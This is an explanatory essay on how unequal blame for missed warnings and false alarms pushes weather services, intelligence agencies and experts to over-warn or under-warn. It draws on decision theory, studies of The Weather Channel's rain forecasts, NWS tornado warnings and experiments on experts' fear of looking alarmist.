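# How blame for misses and false alarms leads institutions to over-warn or under-warn

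## Misses, false alarms and the point at which a forecaster warns

Weather services issue storm warnings, intelligence agencies estimate the chance of an attack, health agencies announce outbreaks, and volcanologists advise officials on evacuation. These forecasters can be wrong in two ways. A *miss* is a harmful event for which the forecaster gave no adequate warning. A *false alarm* is a warning that no harmful event followed. The two errors seldom have equally serious consequences for the forecaster, who may face a reprimand, a lawsuit, a smaller budget or ridicule. Blame is *asymmetric* when one error has worse consequences for the forecaster than the other, which gives the forecaster a reason to guard against that error more. *Over-warning* means warning more than the evidence and the harm to the public justify, and *under-warning* means warning less than they justify.

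A babysitter with a feverish child faces the same problem on a small scale when she decides whether to phone the parents, who are out at dinner. If she phones and the child sleeps it off, she has raised a false alarm and spoiled their evening. If she doesn't phone and the fever turns out to be meningitis, that is a miss. She can't eliminate both errors by trying harder, because an ordinary fever and a dangerous one can look much alike when she has to decide. But she can choose how worried she has to be before she phones.

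### The warning threshold

Call the probability that the fever is dangerous p. A false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and for the moment correct calls cost nothing. Phoning turns out to be a mistake only if the fever is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of phoning is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of silence is pM. Phoning is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

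The right-hand side is the *warning threshold*, the probability of harm above which a forecaster warns. The formula is standard in decision theory, and computer scientists use it to tune programs that sort cases into two classes. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general problem of deciding well when errors carry different penalties.

If the harm of a spoiled evening is F = 1 and a miss is twenty times as bad for the family, then M = 20 and the threshold for phoning is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Most parents would put M far higher, and 20 is used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. When a babysitter phones at a probability of 5%, the call will be a false alarm nineteen times in twenty, but the family should still want her to phone. A long run of false alarms therefore does not prove over-warning.

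The consequences of a miss or a false alarm may differ for the babysitter and the family. Suppose the parents snapped at her the last time she called, and she expects everyone to agree, if the worst happens, that nobody could have known at nine o'clock. For her, a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, so M = 2 and her threshold is 1/3, or 33%. If the chance of danger is 10%, she under-warns by not making a call the family would want. Now suppose a different babysitter works for an agency that dismisses anyone who overlooks a serious illness and mostly ignores needless calls. For her, M = 100 and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If the chance of danger is 2%, she over-warns by making a call the family would not want. Both babysitters read the child's condition correctly, but each sets her threshold by the blame she would face instead of the harm to the family.

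The forecaster's threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty for a miss to the penalty for a false alarm, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Equal penalties, which sound fair, set the threshold at 50%, which would be worse for this family than the babysitter's 33%. The forecaster's threshold matches the family's only if a miss is penalized twenty times as heavily as a false alarm, because a miss is twenty times as bad for the family. Unequal blame is therefore a problem only when the imbalance is the wrong size or in the wrong direction.

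In practice, correct warnings do cost something. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) describes an experiment in which a city must decide whether to keep a drawbridge operator on duty all winter in case ice and debris jam under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator costs $100,000 a year whether or not a flood threatens, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Hiring the operator is therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeds 10%. This calculation follows the American judge Learned Hand's test of negligence, under which a defendant is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The threshold formula also gives 10%, provided the cost of each error is how much more the city loses than it would have with the right choice in the same circumstances. Hiring an operator when no flood threatens wastes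 $100,000. If the city hires no one and a preventable flood occurs, the error costs $900,000, which is the $1,000,000 of damage less the $100,000 saved on wages. The threshold is then 100/(100 + 900), or 10%.

Moving the threshold for a warning reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without improving the forecaster's skill. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with two imaginary analysts who must tell stable authoritarian regimes from unstable ones. The evidence for the two kinds of regime overlaps, and both analysts read it equally well, but one accepts many misses to avoid a single false alarm, while the other accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss. If we plot the share of real crises each one catches against the share of quiet countries each one wrongly flags, they fall at different points on the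 same curve. Only better evidence or better analysis would move them to a higher curve. Tetlock and Mellers worry that blame just moves agencies back and forth along the same curve. An agency criticized for a miss lowers its threshold, becomes known for false alarms, and raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. They call this accountability ping-pong. It is a conjecture about how agencies behave, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which curve the intelligence agencies are on.

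### Misstating the probability

The babysitter both judges the danger and decides what to do about it. Many forecasters only judge the danger, then give a probability to a mayor, a general or a minister, who decides. These forecasters can misstate the probability, which is easy to confuse with shifting the threshold for a warning. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 5% chance, reports 5% and recommends an alert at that level has a low threshold but has told the truth. If the same analyst reports 17%, the recipient cannot tell that the probability has been misstated.

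Blame can produce the second kind of behaviour just as mechanically as the first. Let the forecaster believe p but report r. If the event occurs, critics impose a penalty of a(1 − r)², which grows as the report falls short of certainty. If it does not occur, they impose b·r², which grows with the size of the scare. The weights a and b stand for how harshly they treat each side. The forecaster expects a penalty of

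p·a(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·b·r².

The slope of this expression with respect to r is −2ap(1 − r) + 2b(1 − p)r. Setting the slope to zero gives the report with the lowest expected penalty:

r = ap/(ap + b(1 − p)).

If a = b, the weights cancel and r = p, so the forecaster does best to report the probability they believe. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. If critics are four times as harsh when the event occurs, a forecaster who believes 5% does best to report 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. If critics are four times as harsh when it does not occur, the best report is about 1.3%. In general, the forecaster does best to multiply the odds they believe by a/b. When a/b is 4, odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19.

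The formula above does not depend on squared penalties. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) sets out a more general result. If the penalty in any proper scoring rule is multiplied by a weight that depends on what happened, the best report is the true probability of each outcome times its weight, rescaled so that the reported probabilities add up to one. With two outcomes and weights a and b, this gives the same formula.

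The forecaster's distortion also affects the mayor's decisions. Suppose the mayor orders precautions whenever the reported probability reaches the public's threshold of 4.8%. If a/b = 4, the forecaster reports 4.8% when they actually believe the probability is about 1.2%, so the mayor orders precautions at a quarter of the intended odds without having changed any policy. A mayor who knew the ratio a/b could correct for this by dividing the reported odds by four, but mayors do not usually know it.

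In the extreme case, nobody looks at a forecast unless disaster strikes. Then b = 0, and the best report is 100% for anything that could happen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and only then asks whether anyone had predicted the rush. A forecaster who expects such a review gains by exaggerating, because nobody checks predictions of rushes that never come. Lerch and colleagues simulated the effect. They drew 10,000 observations, each the sum of a part that forecasters could see and a part that was noise. One forecaster reported the visible part. Another, the "extremist", reported the visible part plus 2.5. Over all the draws, the honest forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the largest 5% of observations the order reversed, with 1.35 for the honest forecaster and 1.16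 for the extremist. The reversal disappears when the visible part dominates the noise, so the problem mainly affects events that are hard to predict, which include most of the disasters people want warnings about.

Some people defend the inflated number. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence among the objections to scoring analysts. According to this defence, underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one that an analyst may reasonably raise the probability if nothing else will bring about the right policy. Underestimating is often much worse, but that supports a low threshold for warning rather than a higher estimate. In their paper on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers discuss leaders who find even a 1% chance of a miss intolerable, a view often attributed to US Vice President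 Dick Cheney on Iraqi weapons. In the formula, such leaders set M at 99 times F. Tetlock and Mellers argue that leaders may defend that ratio in public but should not press analysts for a higher estimate.

### How people judge a forecast afterwards

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Checking it takes many forecasts, because a single outcome cannot refute any probability except zero or one. The check can reveal a misstated probability. If a thousand separate events each have a 5% chance, about 50 will occur, which is consistent with the forecasts of someone who honestly said 5% but far below the 170 implied by forecasts of 17%. The check cannot reveal a shifted warning threshold, because a bare "warning" or "no warning" gives no probability to compare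 with the outcomes. Judging whether such a forecaster is too reluctant or too quick to warn requires saying how bad each kind of error is. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be useless, since one who gives the long-run average every day will be well calibrated but will never distinguish a dangerous day from a safe one. Even so, few professions have a good record of calibration. Tetlock and Mellers name meteorologists and racetrack handicappers among those that do.

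*Outcome bias* is judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the doctor's decision at 0.85 when the man lived and at −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions and the instructions asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. That experiment had only twenty subjects, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692, showing each person just one ending, and found a larger gap, with ratings of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The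 gap persisted among the few dozen participants who said that outcomes should not count. Baron and Hershey concede that an outcome is sometimes fair evidence. If an inquiry cannot find out what a forecaster knew, a disaster makes it somewhat more likely that the forecaster overlooked something. But the students knew everything the doctor knew, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

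*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning of it than it was beforehand, which distorts judgements of its probability. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event was inevitable, and believing that one could have foreseen it. They separate these from learning. A doctor who finds a tumour on a new X-ray should use that finding to plan treatment, but would be wrong to conclude from it that a colleague should have seen the tumour on last year's X-ray. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic 1975 experiment, in which students read about a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won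 gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, many with invented outcomes. In every one, people who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The follow-up experiment, in which people try to answer as if they did not know the ending, has replicated less consistently. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. Seda and colleagues (2025) report one of the failures in another paper titled *Hindsight Bias*. Their 431 Brazilian participants showed no significant difference, and pooling all the comparisons left only a small effect. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, has the same design, the same interest in depressive symptoms and a nearly identically worded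 result, so the two may well be one dataset. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on hindsight bias across many settings. A weak result with short vignettes about remote events does not overturn them, but it is a reason to doubt that the effect has one fixed size.

The drawbridge experiment tested how hindsight bias affects judgments about whether a warning threshold was met. Kamin and Rachlinski played a taped hearing to 76 Stanford students and told them all to use the 10% cut-off. Some heard a planning committee debate whether to hire the operator, and 24% of them said yes. Others heard practically the same testimony in a trial held after the city had declined and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found that the city should have hired the operator. An instruction from the judge to imagine other possible outcomes made no difference (56%, against 58% without it). Because the costs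 were fixed, the shift had to come either from the probability that people assigned to the flood or from a wish to blame somebody, which they then justified as a judgment of probability. The data cannot fully separate the two. Either way, a city that followed the advice of three quarters of the first group would more likely than not have lost a trial judged by the second. Kamin and Rachlinski expect potential defendants to respond by spending more on precautions than the costs and benefits warrant.

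Hindsight can push towards under-warning as well as over-warning. In Fischhoff's experiment, being told that a stalemate had occurred made it seem more likely in retrospect, just as being told of a victory did. After an evacuation without an eruption, it can seem obvious that the volcano was going to stay quiet, and the official who emptied the town looks foolish. Hindsight bias and outcome bias both add to the blame for whichever error people examine. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, but a costly false alarm is a bad outcome too.

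### A statement that nobody can score

Both formulas assume that the forecaster gives a definite warning or number. A forecaster can also avoid blame by saying something that no outcome could contradict. "The situation could deteriorate" is consistent with both war and peace. Tetlock and Mellers point out that readers may take "could" to mean 20% or 80%, and that critics cannot attach a penalty to r if it has no value. They regard such wording as a prudent response by intelligence agencies to capricious blame. The overall severity of blame affects this choice, because doubling the penalties on both sides doubles the blame a forecaster avoids by committing to nothing, even though it changes neither the threshold nor the best report.

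People who study or rely on warnings draw on these mechanisms to support four views of what blame does. The first is that critics punish misses more than false alarms, so forecasters over-warn, as some weather forecasters do with rain. The second is that false alarms are punished more, at least for experts with a reputation to lose, so they practise reticence, holding back warnings they privately think are justified. The third is that the amount of blame matters more than its direction, and forecasters who fear both errors become vague. The fourth is that warnings do lean towards false alarms but this is not a defect, because misses usually hurt the public more. On this view, a forecaster who warns early and is mostly wrong may be doing what the public needs.

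## The view that misses are blamed more, so forecasters over-warn

Nate Silver, an American statistician famous for forecasting elections, gives the best-known statement of this view in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He writes that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic, but when predicted rain doesn't come, they enjoy the sunshine and forget the forecast. A company that sells forecasts to the public can therefore please its audience by predicting more rain than it expects. Meteorologists call this a *wet bias*, and Silver believes most commercial forecasts have one, probably on purpose. His main example is The Weather Channel, an American cable network and website. Bruce Rose, a former vice president there, told him that if the forecast had "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble".

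Some survey evidence supports the claim that the public forgives false alarms. In *That's not what my app says*, a survey about weather apps, a significant majority of respondents did not regard a forecast of rain as inaccurate just because no rain fell where they were. But some people lose money when a forecast is too gloomy, and they have reason to remember it. Rhodes (2026), in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, reports complaints from British tourist attractions, including Chester Zoo, about apps that show a single rain cloud for a mostly dry day and may put visitors off.

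In *The weatherman is not a moron*, a blog post on Silver's magazine article of the same name, the climate scientist Judith Curry thinks the bias reflects the fact that people mind getting soaked more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. That is a good reason to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 5%, but people can do so if forecasters tell them the chance is 5%.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

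*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) provides the most detailed evidence on The Weather Channel. The company did not archive its forecasts, so the two engineers copied them from its website each day from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. They chose one place in every US state, then dropped eight where the nearest weather station was too far away or at too different a height. The remaining 42 sites yielded 169,163 forecasts of the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., made up to nine days ahead.

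The same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but rain fell 18.0% of the time, a mean excess of 5.2 percentage points. The excess was 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points in the colder half of the year. The largest errors were in the low forecasts. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

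The company gave that 20% figure 4,930 times, in more than a quarter of its same-day forecasts. The 20% forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 14.5 percentage points on average. They account for 4.1 of the 5.2 percentage points of excess across all same-day forecasts, or about four fifths of the wet bias.

### Whether blame explains the pattern

Under the misreporting formula, the forecaster multiplies the odds they believe by the ratio of the two penalties. Suppose The Weather Channel's forecasters privately believed there was a 5.5% chance of rain and reported 20%. The believed odds are 0.055/0.945, or 0.058, and the reported odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, so the penalty for unexpected rain would have to be about 4.3 times the penalty for unexpected sunshine. The same ratio would turn a believed 50% into a reported 81%, and a believed 30% into 65%.

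Bickel and Kim's data rule this out. If the ratio had been 4.3 throughout, rain would have fallen after only 19% of the forecasts of 50%. The company issued 909 such forecasts for the same day, and they passed Bickel and Kim's calibration test, which required rain after roughly 46% to 54% of them. At 80%, the formula predicts rain after 48% of forecasts, but the true figure was within about four points of 80%, so whatever inflated the low forecasts did not inflate the high ones.

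A supporter of the blame view could reply that blame does not grow smoothly as the forecast chance of rain falls. Samuel Hammond, a reader who cited Silver's book in a discussion on the economics site Econlib, suggests that people hear a 5% chance as "I don't need my umbrella". When it rains after one such forecast in twenty, they blame the forecaster and forget the nineteen dry days. If audiences read small chances as zero, a company has a reason to raise 5% to 20% but little reason to raise 50% to 81%, because anyone who hears 50% already knows it might rain. This version fits the calibrated upper half of the scale much better, but it fits the bottom less well. A company afraid of being blamed for unexpected rain should be most wary of saying 0%, yet The Weather Channel said it in a quarter of its same-day forecasts, and rain sometimes followed. Many of those forecasts may have been for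 cloudless days in places like Phoenix, where the risk was tiny.

Bickel and Kim offer a more mundane explanation, which they learned about from the company. The Weather Channel's meteorologists edited a computer forecast's description of the weather, perhaps changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities themselves. A program then looked for the smallest change to the underlying numbers, including the chance of rain, that would make them match the new description. The program counted any chance up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all the dry values as nearly equivalent. An edit could therefore move a forecast from 5% to 20% without anyone intending to exaggerate. This would explain why the errors cluster below 30% and why the company issued oddly few forecasts of 10%. Bickel and Kim say only that the bias "could be a by-product" of the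 tool, and they did not test this by running forecasts through the program.

A badly designed computer model can also produce a wet bias, so an average bias alone doesn't show that forecasters fear blame. The meteorologists rarely changed the computer's forecasts more than six days ahead. Its eight-day forecasts were too wet by 0.052, the same as the same-day forecasts, while its seven-day forecasts were too dry by 0.015. Much of the eight-day excess arose because the computer predicted a 60% chance of rain so often, in 4,082 of 16,815 forecasts.

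Bruce Rose, whose remark Silver quotes, also explained the editing tool to Bickel and Kim. His two accounts are compatible. The tool may have created the bias, and the company may have seen no reason to fix it because viewers preferred the biased forecasts. Rose's remark is good evidence that someone senior thought an unbiased forecast would cause complaints, but it doesn't show that fear of complaints produced the 20% forecasts. The larger summer bias fits both explanations, because in summer people plan more picnics and forecasters have more reason to add "isolated thunder" to a forecast.

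The company did adjust one kind of forecast to suit its audience. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the company deliberately avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed people would take them as an admission of ignorance. Silver describes commercial forecasters rounding such forecasts up to 60% or down to 40%. This shows that the company would sacrifice accuracy for appearances, but not that it preferred to forecast rain, since rounding can go either way.

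### Rain forecasts from other years and other forecasters

In a far larger 2011 study, Bickel and colleagues compared almost 13 million forecasts with rainfall at 734 US weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The forecasts came from The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service (the government's forecaster), and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that supplies forecasts to other businesses.

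Averaged over all lead times, The Weather Channel's forecasts understated the chance of rain by about one percentage point. Its next-day forecasts still overstated it, by 3.2 points in the colder half of the year and 0.6 points in the warmer half. The earlier study had found the opposite seasonal pattern, with next-day excesses of 1.4 points in the colder months and 6.4 in the warmer ones. Resentment over ruined picnics does not easily explain a bias that almost vanished in the warmer months, when people picnic most. However, the two studies used different sites, and the later one left out same-day forecasts, where the bias had been greatest. Some next-day forecasts also understated the chance of rain, which fell 84% of the time when the company gave it a 70% chance.

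National Weather Service forecasts were too dry by 1.7 to 6.0 points, depending on the season and how far ahead they looked. Part of this bias may come from how the agency displayed its forecasts. Its website did not show chances of 0% and seldom showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero, as they thought most readers would. Any small chance left blank made the agency's forecasts look drier than they were, so commercial pressure may not explain the whole gap between the agency and The Weather Channel.

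CustomWeather is a harder case for Silver. He writes that the wet bias gets worse as forecasts move away from the government's data and closer to the consumer, a finding he credits to Eric Floehr, who co-wrote the 2011 study. Yet CustomWeather's forecasts were too dry at every lead time in both seasons. Its next-day forecasts for the warmer months gave an average 26.0% chance of rain, but rain fell 32.4% of the time, the largest bias in the study. CustomWeather was a private company, though it sold mainly to other businesses, which may have shielded it from the public's complaints.

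Silver cites a study of local television forecasters in Kansas City, where it stayed dry about a third of the time after they had announced a 100% chance of rain. This serious error could reflect overconfidence as easily as a wet bias. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often it rained after the same forecasters had ruled it out.

In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) examined Oklahoma City forecasts from three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service between January 1994 and March 1995. Only two of the media outlets gave numerical chances of rain for the week ahead. Others used a picture of a cloud or a phrase such as "kind of crummy", which nobody could score. Both outlets that gave numbers had a dry bias, which was larger for days further ahead. When they forecast a 0% chance, it rained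 about 12% of the time. In one outlet's seven-day forecasts, rain was slightly more common after a forecast of 0% than after one of 20%. These forecasters had the same kind of public as those in Kansas City, but they understated the chance of rain.

Since October 2025, meteorologists at the University of Reading in Britain have compared the BBC Weather and Met Office apps with measurements from the university's observatory. According to Rhodes, the apps rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time on average, but it rained 12% of the time. Saga's *How the weather forecast really works* says it rained 10% to 12% of the time.

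Perfectly calibrated forecasts could produce those numbers, although they sound like a wet bias and the Reading team describes them as an overestimate. Suppose an app gives a 60% chance of rain for 17% of the periods it covers and a 2% chance for the rest. If both probabilities are right, it will rain 0.17 × 60% + 0.83 × 2%, or about 12% of the time. To demonstrate a wet bias, researchers need to group the forecasts by stated probability and count how often it rained in each group, as Bickel and Kim did.

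Silver's own article describes a case in which forecasters warned too little because they worried about the public's reaction. In April 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. Given the agency's past errors, there was about a 35% chance that the water would go over the levees. The forecasters published only the 49-foot prediction, and later told researchers they had feared that people would lose confidence in a forecast that admitted uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes.

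### US tornado warnings

A tornado warning is a yes-or-no decision, so blame affects how likely a tornado must seem before forecasters issue a warning, rather than a probability they state. The National Weather Service has to report its performance against yearly goals for the share of tornadoes it detects, the minutes of notice it gives, and the *false alarm ratio* (the share of warnings that no tornado follows).

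Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, used the agency's records from 1986 to 2016 to work out when the threshold for issuing a warning had moved. They looked for years in which detections and false alarms rose or fell together without a change in skill. The calculation depends on the share of storms worrying forecasters that produce a tornado, which they assumed to be one in ten. They report that other values would change the numbers but not the pattern.

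Skill improved in the early 1990s, probably because of a new radar network. In the late 1990s the agency seems to have lowered its threshold for issuing warnings. It warned of 51% of tornadoes before touchdown in 1996 and 63% in 1999, and false alarms rose only a little. Glahn (2005) called an earlier version of the analysis provocative and noted that Brooks had presented the change of threshold as one possible interpretation.

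Official goals soon moved in the same direction. According to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006), the agency aimed to keep its false alarm ratio to 70% in the 2004 fiscal year but reached 74%. It relaxed the goal to 73% for 2005, reached 77%, and relaxed the goal again to 75% for 2006. Over the same period it raised its goal for detecting tornadoes from 72% to 76%. NOAA, the agency's parent body, explained the failure in 2005 by saying that detecting more tornadoes with the technology of the time meant raising more false alarms. It added that emergency managers and the media had said in surveys that extra false alarms were "tolerable" in return for better detection and more notice. This is close to Silver's description of users who mind a miss more than a false alarm. But NOAA had an obvious motive to quote them, because it was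 explaining why it had missed a goal.

In May 2011 a tornado killed 161 people in Joplin, Missouri. The tornadoes of that spring led to calls for fewer false alarms, and from 2012 forecasters became slower to warn. If misses always attracted more blame, a disaster on that scale should have made them quicker. Brooks and Correia found that the share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown fell from 70% in 2011 to 47% in 2014, and was 50% in 2016. The share with no warning at all, even after touchdown, rose from 21% in 2011 to 36% in 2016. Advance warnings came an average of 15.6 minutes before touchdown between 2012 and 2016, down from 18.8 minutes in earlier years. False alarms also became less common and overall skill hardly changed, which is what a higher threshold for warning would produce. In Brooks and Correia's model, reducing the false alarm ratio by one percentage point from its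 level at the time lowers the detection rate by about two points.

The same agency also warns of severe thunderstorms, and nobody was pressing it to reduce false alarms for those. Its performance on thunderstorms barely changed in 2012, so a general problem at the agency is less likely to explain the drop in tornado detection. Tornadoes had not become much harder to detect either, since changes in their strength explain less than a tenth of the drop. But forecasters also began issuing shorter warnings in 2012, typically lasting 30 minutes instead of 45. Shorter warnings by themselves reduce detection and advance notice, so the change in the warning threshold was not the only cause.

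These events match half of the "accountability ping-pong" that Tetlock and Mellers imagined for intelligence agencies. The records don't show why the forecasters responded this way. They may have wanted to avoid criticism, or they may have agreed that frequent false alarms were bad for the public.

In *The Crisis in the National Weather Service*, Smith (2026), a meteorologist and critic of the agency, says that warnings had been getting steadily more accurate until the Joplin disaster. He blames the decline that followed on a flawed official report about the disaster and a loss of confidence within the agency. He agrees with Brooks and Correia about when the change happened, but he thinks the warnings got worse, while they think forecasters kept much the same skill and changed their threshold for warning.

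Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) extend the record to the 2022 fiscal year in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*. They found that the agency had met its false alarm goal in nine of the previous twelve years but had not met its detection or notice goals since 2011. Staff and others they interviewed acknowledged the decline. The evaluators could not establish its cause themselves, though they cite Brooks and Correia's explanation. The current goal for the false alarm ratio is 71%, stricter than the 74% the agency had planned in 2006 for every year from 2007 to 2011. The detection and notice goals, now 72% and 13 minutes, are harder to compare with the old ones because in October 2007 the agency changed how it scores both.

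The higher threshold mostly affected weak tornadoes. Brooks and Correia found that detection fell most in the two lowest damage categories, and Bewley and colleagues found that the agency had kept meeting its goal for advance notice of the most destructive tornadoes. The extra misses are therefore less harmful than you would infer from the overall figures.

Even after 2012, the agency accepts far more false alarms than correct warnings. It issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 (Graham, 2026). If it only just met its goal of a 71% false alarm ratio, no tornado followed about 2,140 of them, and the storms it warned about had a 29% chance, on average, of producing one. The minimum probability at which forecasters issue a warning can't be higher than that average, so if they apply it consistently, they treat a miss as at least 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether this is over-warning or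 under-warning depends on how much worse a miss is for the public, and Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated it.

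## The view that false alarms are blamed more, so experts stay silent

The National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings a year, so its critics can count how many were right. But an expert on rare catastrophes may issue only one warning in her career. If she thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and it would be bad enough that the public would want to prepare at those odds, her warning is justified. There is still a 95% chance that nothing will happen and she will look like an alarmist. Supporters of this view think experts expect this and keep quiet.

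Even if she keeps giving warnings, she may never be proved right. If she warns of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is about 60% (0.95 to the power of ten). Listeners who reasoned carefully would allow for this. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that her 5% estimates are accurate and that her warnings never come true. One false alarm should lower his confidence in her estimates from 50% to about 49%, and ten in a row should lower it to about 37%. Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022) is a popular version of this argument. Woods asks people to respond to a false alarm by considering how likely the danger was and whether that justified precautions, rather than writing off the person who gave the warning.

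The villagers may have a reason for their impatience, though. A contributor to the discussion of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an online essay, imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, while for his neighbours it is ten times as bad. An alarm is then worthwhile for the shepherd when the chance of an attack is above about 1%, but for his neighbours only when it is above about 9%. If he raises the alarm at 5%, it isn't worth their while to answer, and eventually they stop coming. An experiment on weather warnings by psychologists at the University of Washington gives some support to that last step. According to PreventionWeb, it found that false alarms made people less willing to take precautions. So false alarms do some damage, and experts under-warn only if the blame they fear is out of proportion to that damage.

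### Experiments on the fear of looking alarmist

The main evidence that people hold back warnings for this reason comes from *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. Caviola's list of publications gives no journal for it.

In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who believed there was a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without it, the virus would kill millions. A 5% chance is far above any reasonable threshold for buying the vaccine. Even if the virus killed only two million people and we valued each life at $1 million, the loss would be $2 trillion, and the vaccine would be worth buying at any probability above 0.5%.

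Half the participants learned that their names would be public if they warned, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. Both groups were assured that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so participants should not have expected an anonymous warning to be less effective. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about blame for warning averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

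Study 2 tested whether unlikely dangers make people especially nervous. It asked 539 Americans to imagine warning of a storm. In one version the storm had only a 1% chance of striking but would kill 100 million people, and in the other it was 99% likely and would kill one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but a warning about the unlikely storm will nearly always look wrong. Participants would warn under their own names unless they gave up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. Their willingness to pay averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and they also feared more blame over the unlikely storm. Another 381 participants, in China, were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they read about. Caviola and colleagues suggest that a more collectivist culture may explain this, but a comparison of two samples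 can't establish that.

The same pattern appeared among people whose warnings might be taken seriously. In Study 3, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined that only they knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, and chose whether to sign a newspaper article about it. They were more inclined to stay anonymous when the threat was a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of losing $1 million. In Study 4, 500 AI researchers considered two kinds of risk from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe risk (an average of 3.56) than for warning of a likely but moderate one (2.96).

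In Study 5, people were much more willing to warn of an unlikely catastrophe if others had already done so, because they would not have to take the blame alone. Caviola and colleagues used a simulation to show how this could start a cascade. The people who think the danger most likely, or who care least about their reputations, speak first and make it safer for the next person to speak. The public would then hear first from those with the most extreme estimates, which could make a sound warning easy to dismiss.

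Study 8 tested whether warners are right to expect blame. Participants rated a decision to warn as less justifiable when the danger did not materialize than when it did. A sample of judges and lawyers showed the same outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey also found in ratings of a surgeon's decision. In Study 9, people blamed a mistaken warner less and trusted her more if she had said that the danger was unlikely but worth preparing for.

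Stating low odds can also make an expert's warning less convincing. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) described a doctor giving a cancer patient's prognosis. People found the doctor less credible when the forecast was a 9% chance of dying within five years than when it was a 91% chance of surviving that period, although the two forecasts are the same. An expert who says "5%" may therefore protect her reputation but have her warning ignored.

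### What the experiments leave open

Participants in these studies only imagined giving a warning, so none of them risked a job or a grant, and people are not always good at predicting what they would do. The differences were also modest. In Study 1 the gap was about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and even participants who would have had to warn publicly said they were, on average, slightly more likely than not to do it.

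Some of the studies did not measure whether experts stay silent. In Study 2 everybody warned, and the study tested only whether they would pay to hide their names. In Study 3 lower scores meant a stronger preference for anonymity, so averages of 3.87 and 4.14 out of 5 suggest that the policymakers mostly leaned towards signing their names. Study 4 recorded how much AI researchers worry about criticism, but some of those who worry may warn anyway.

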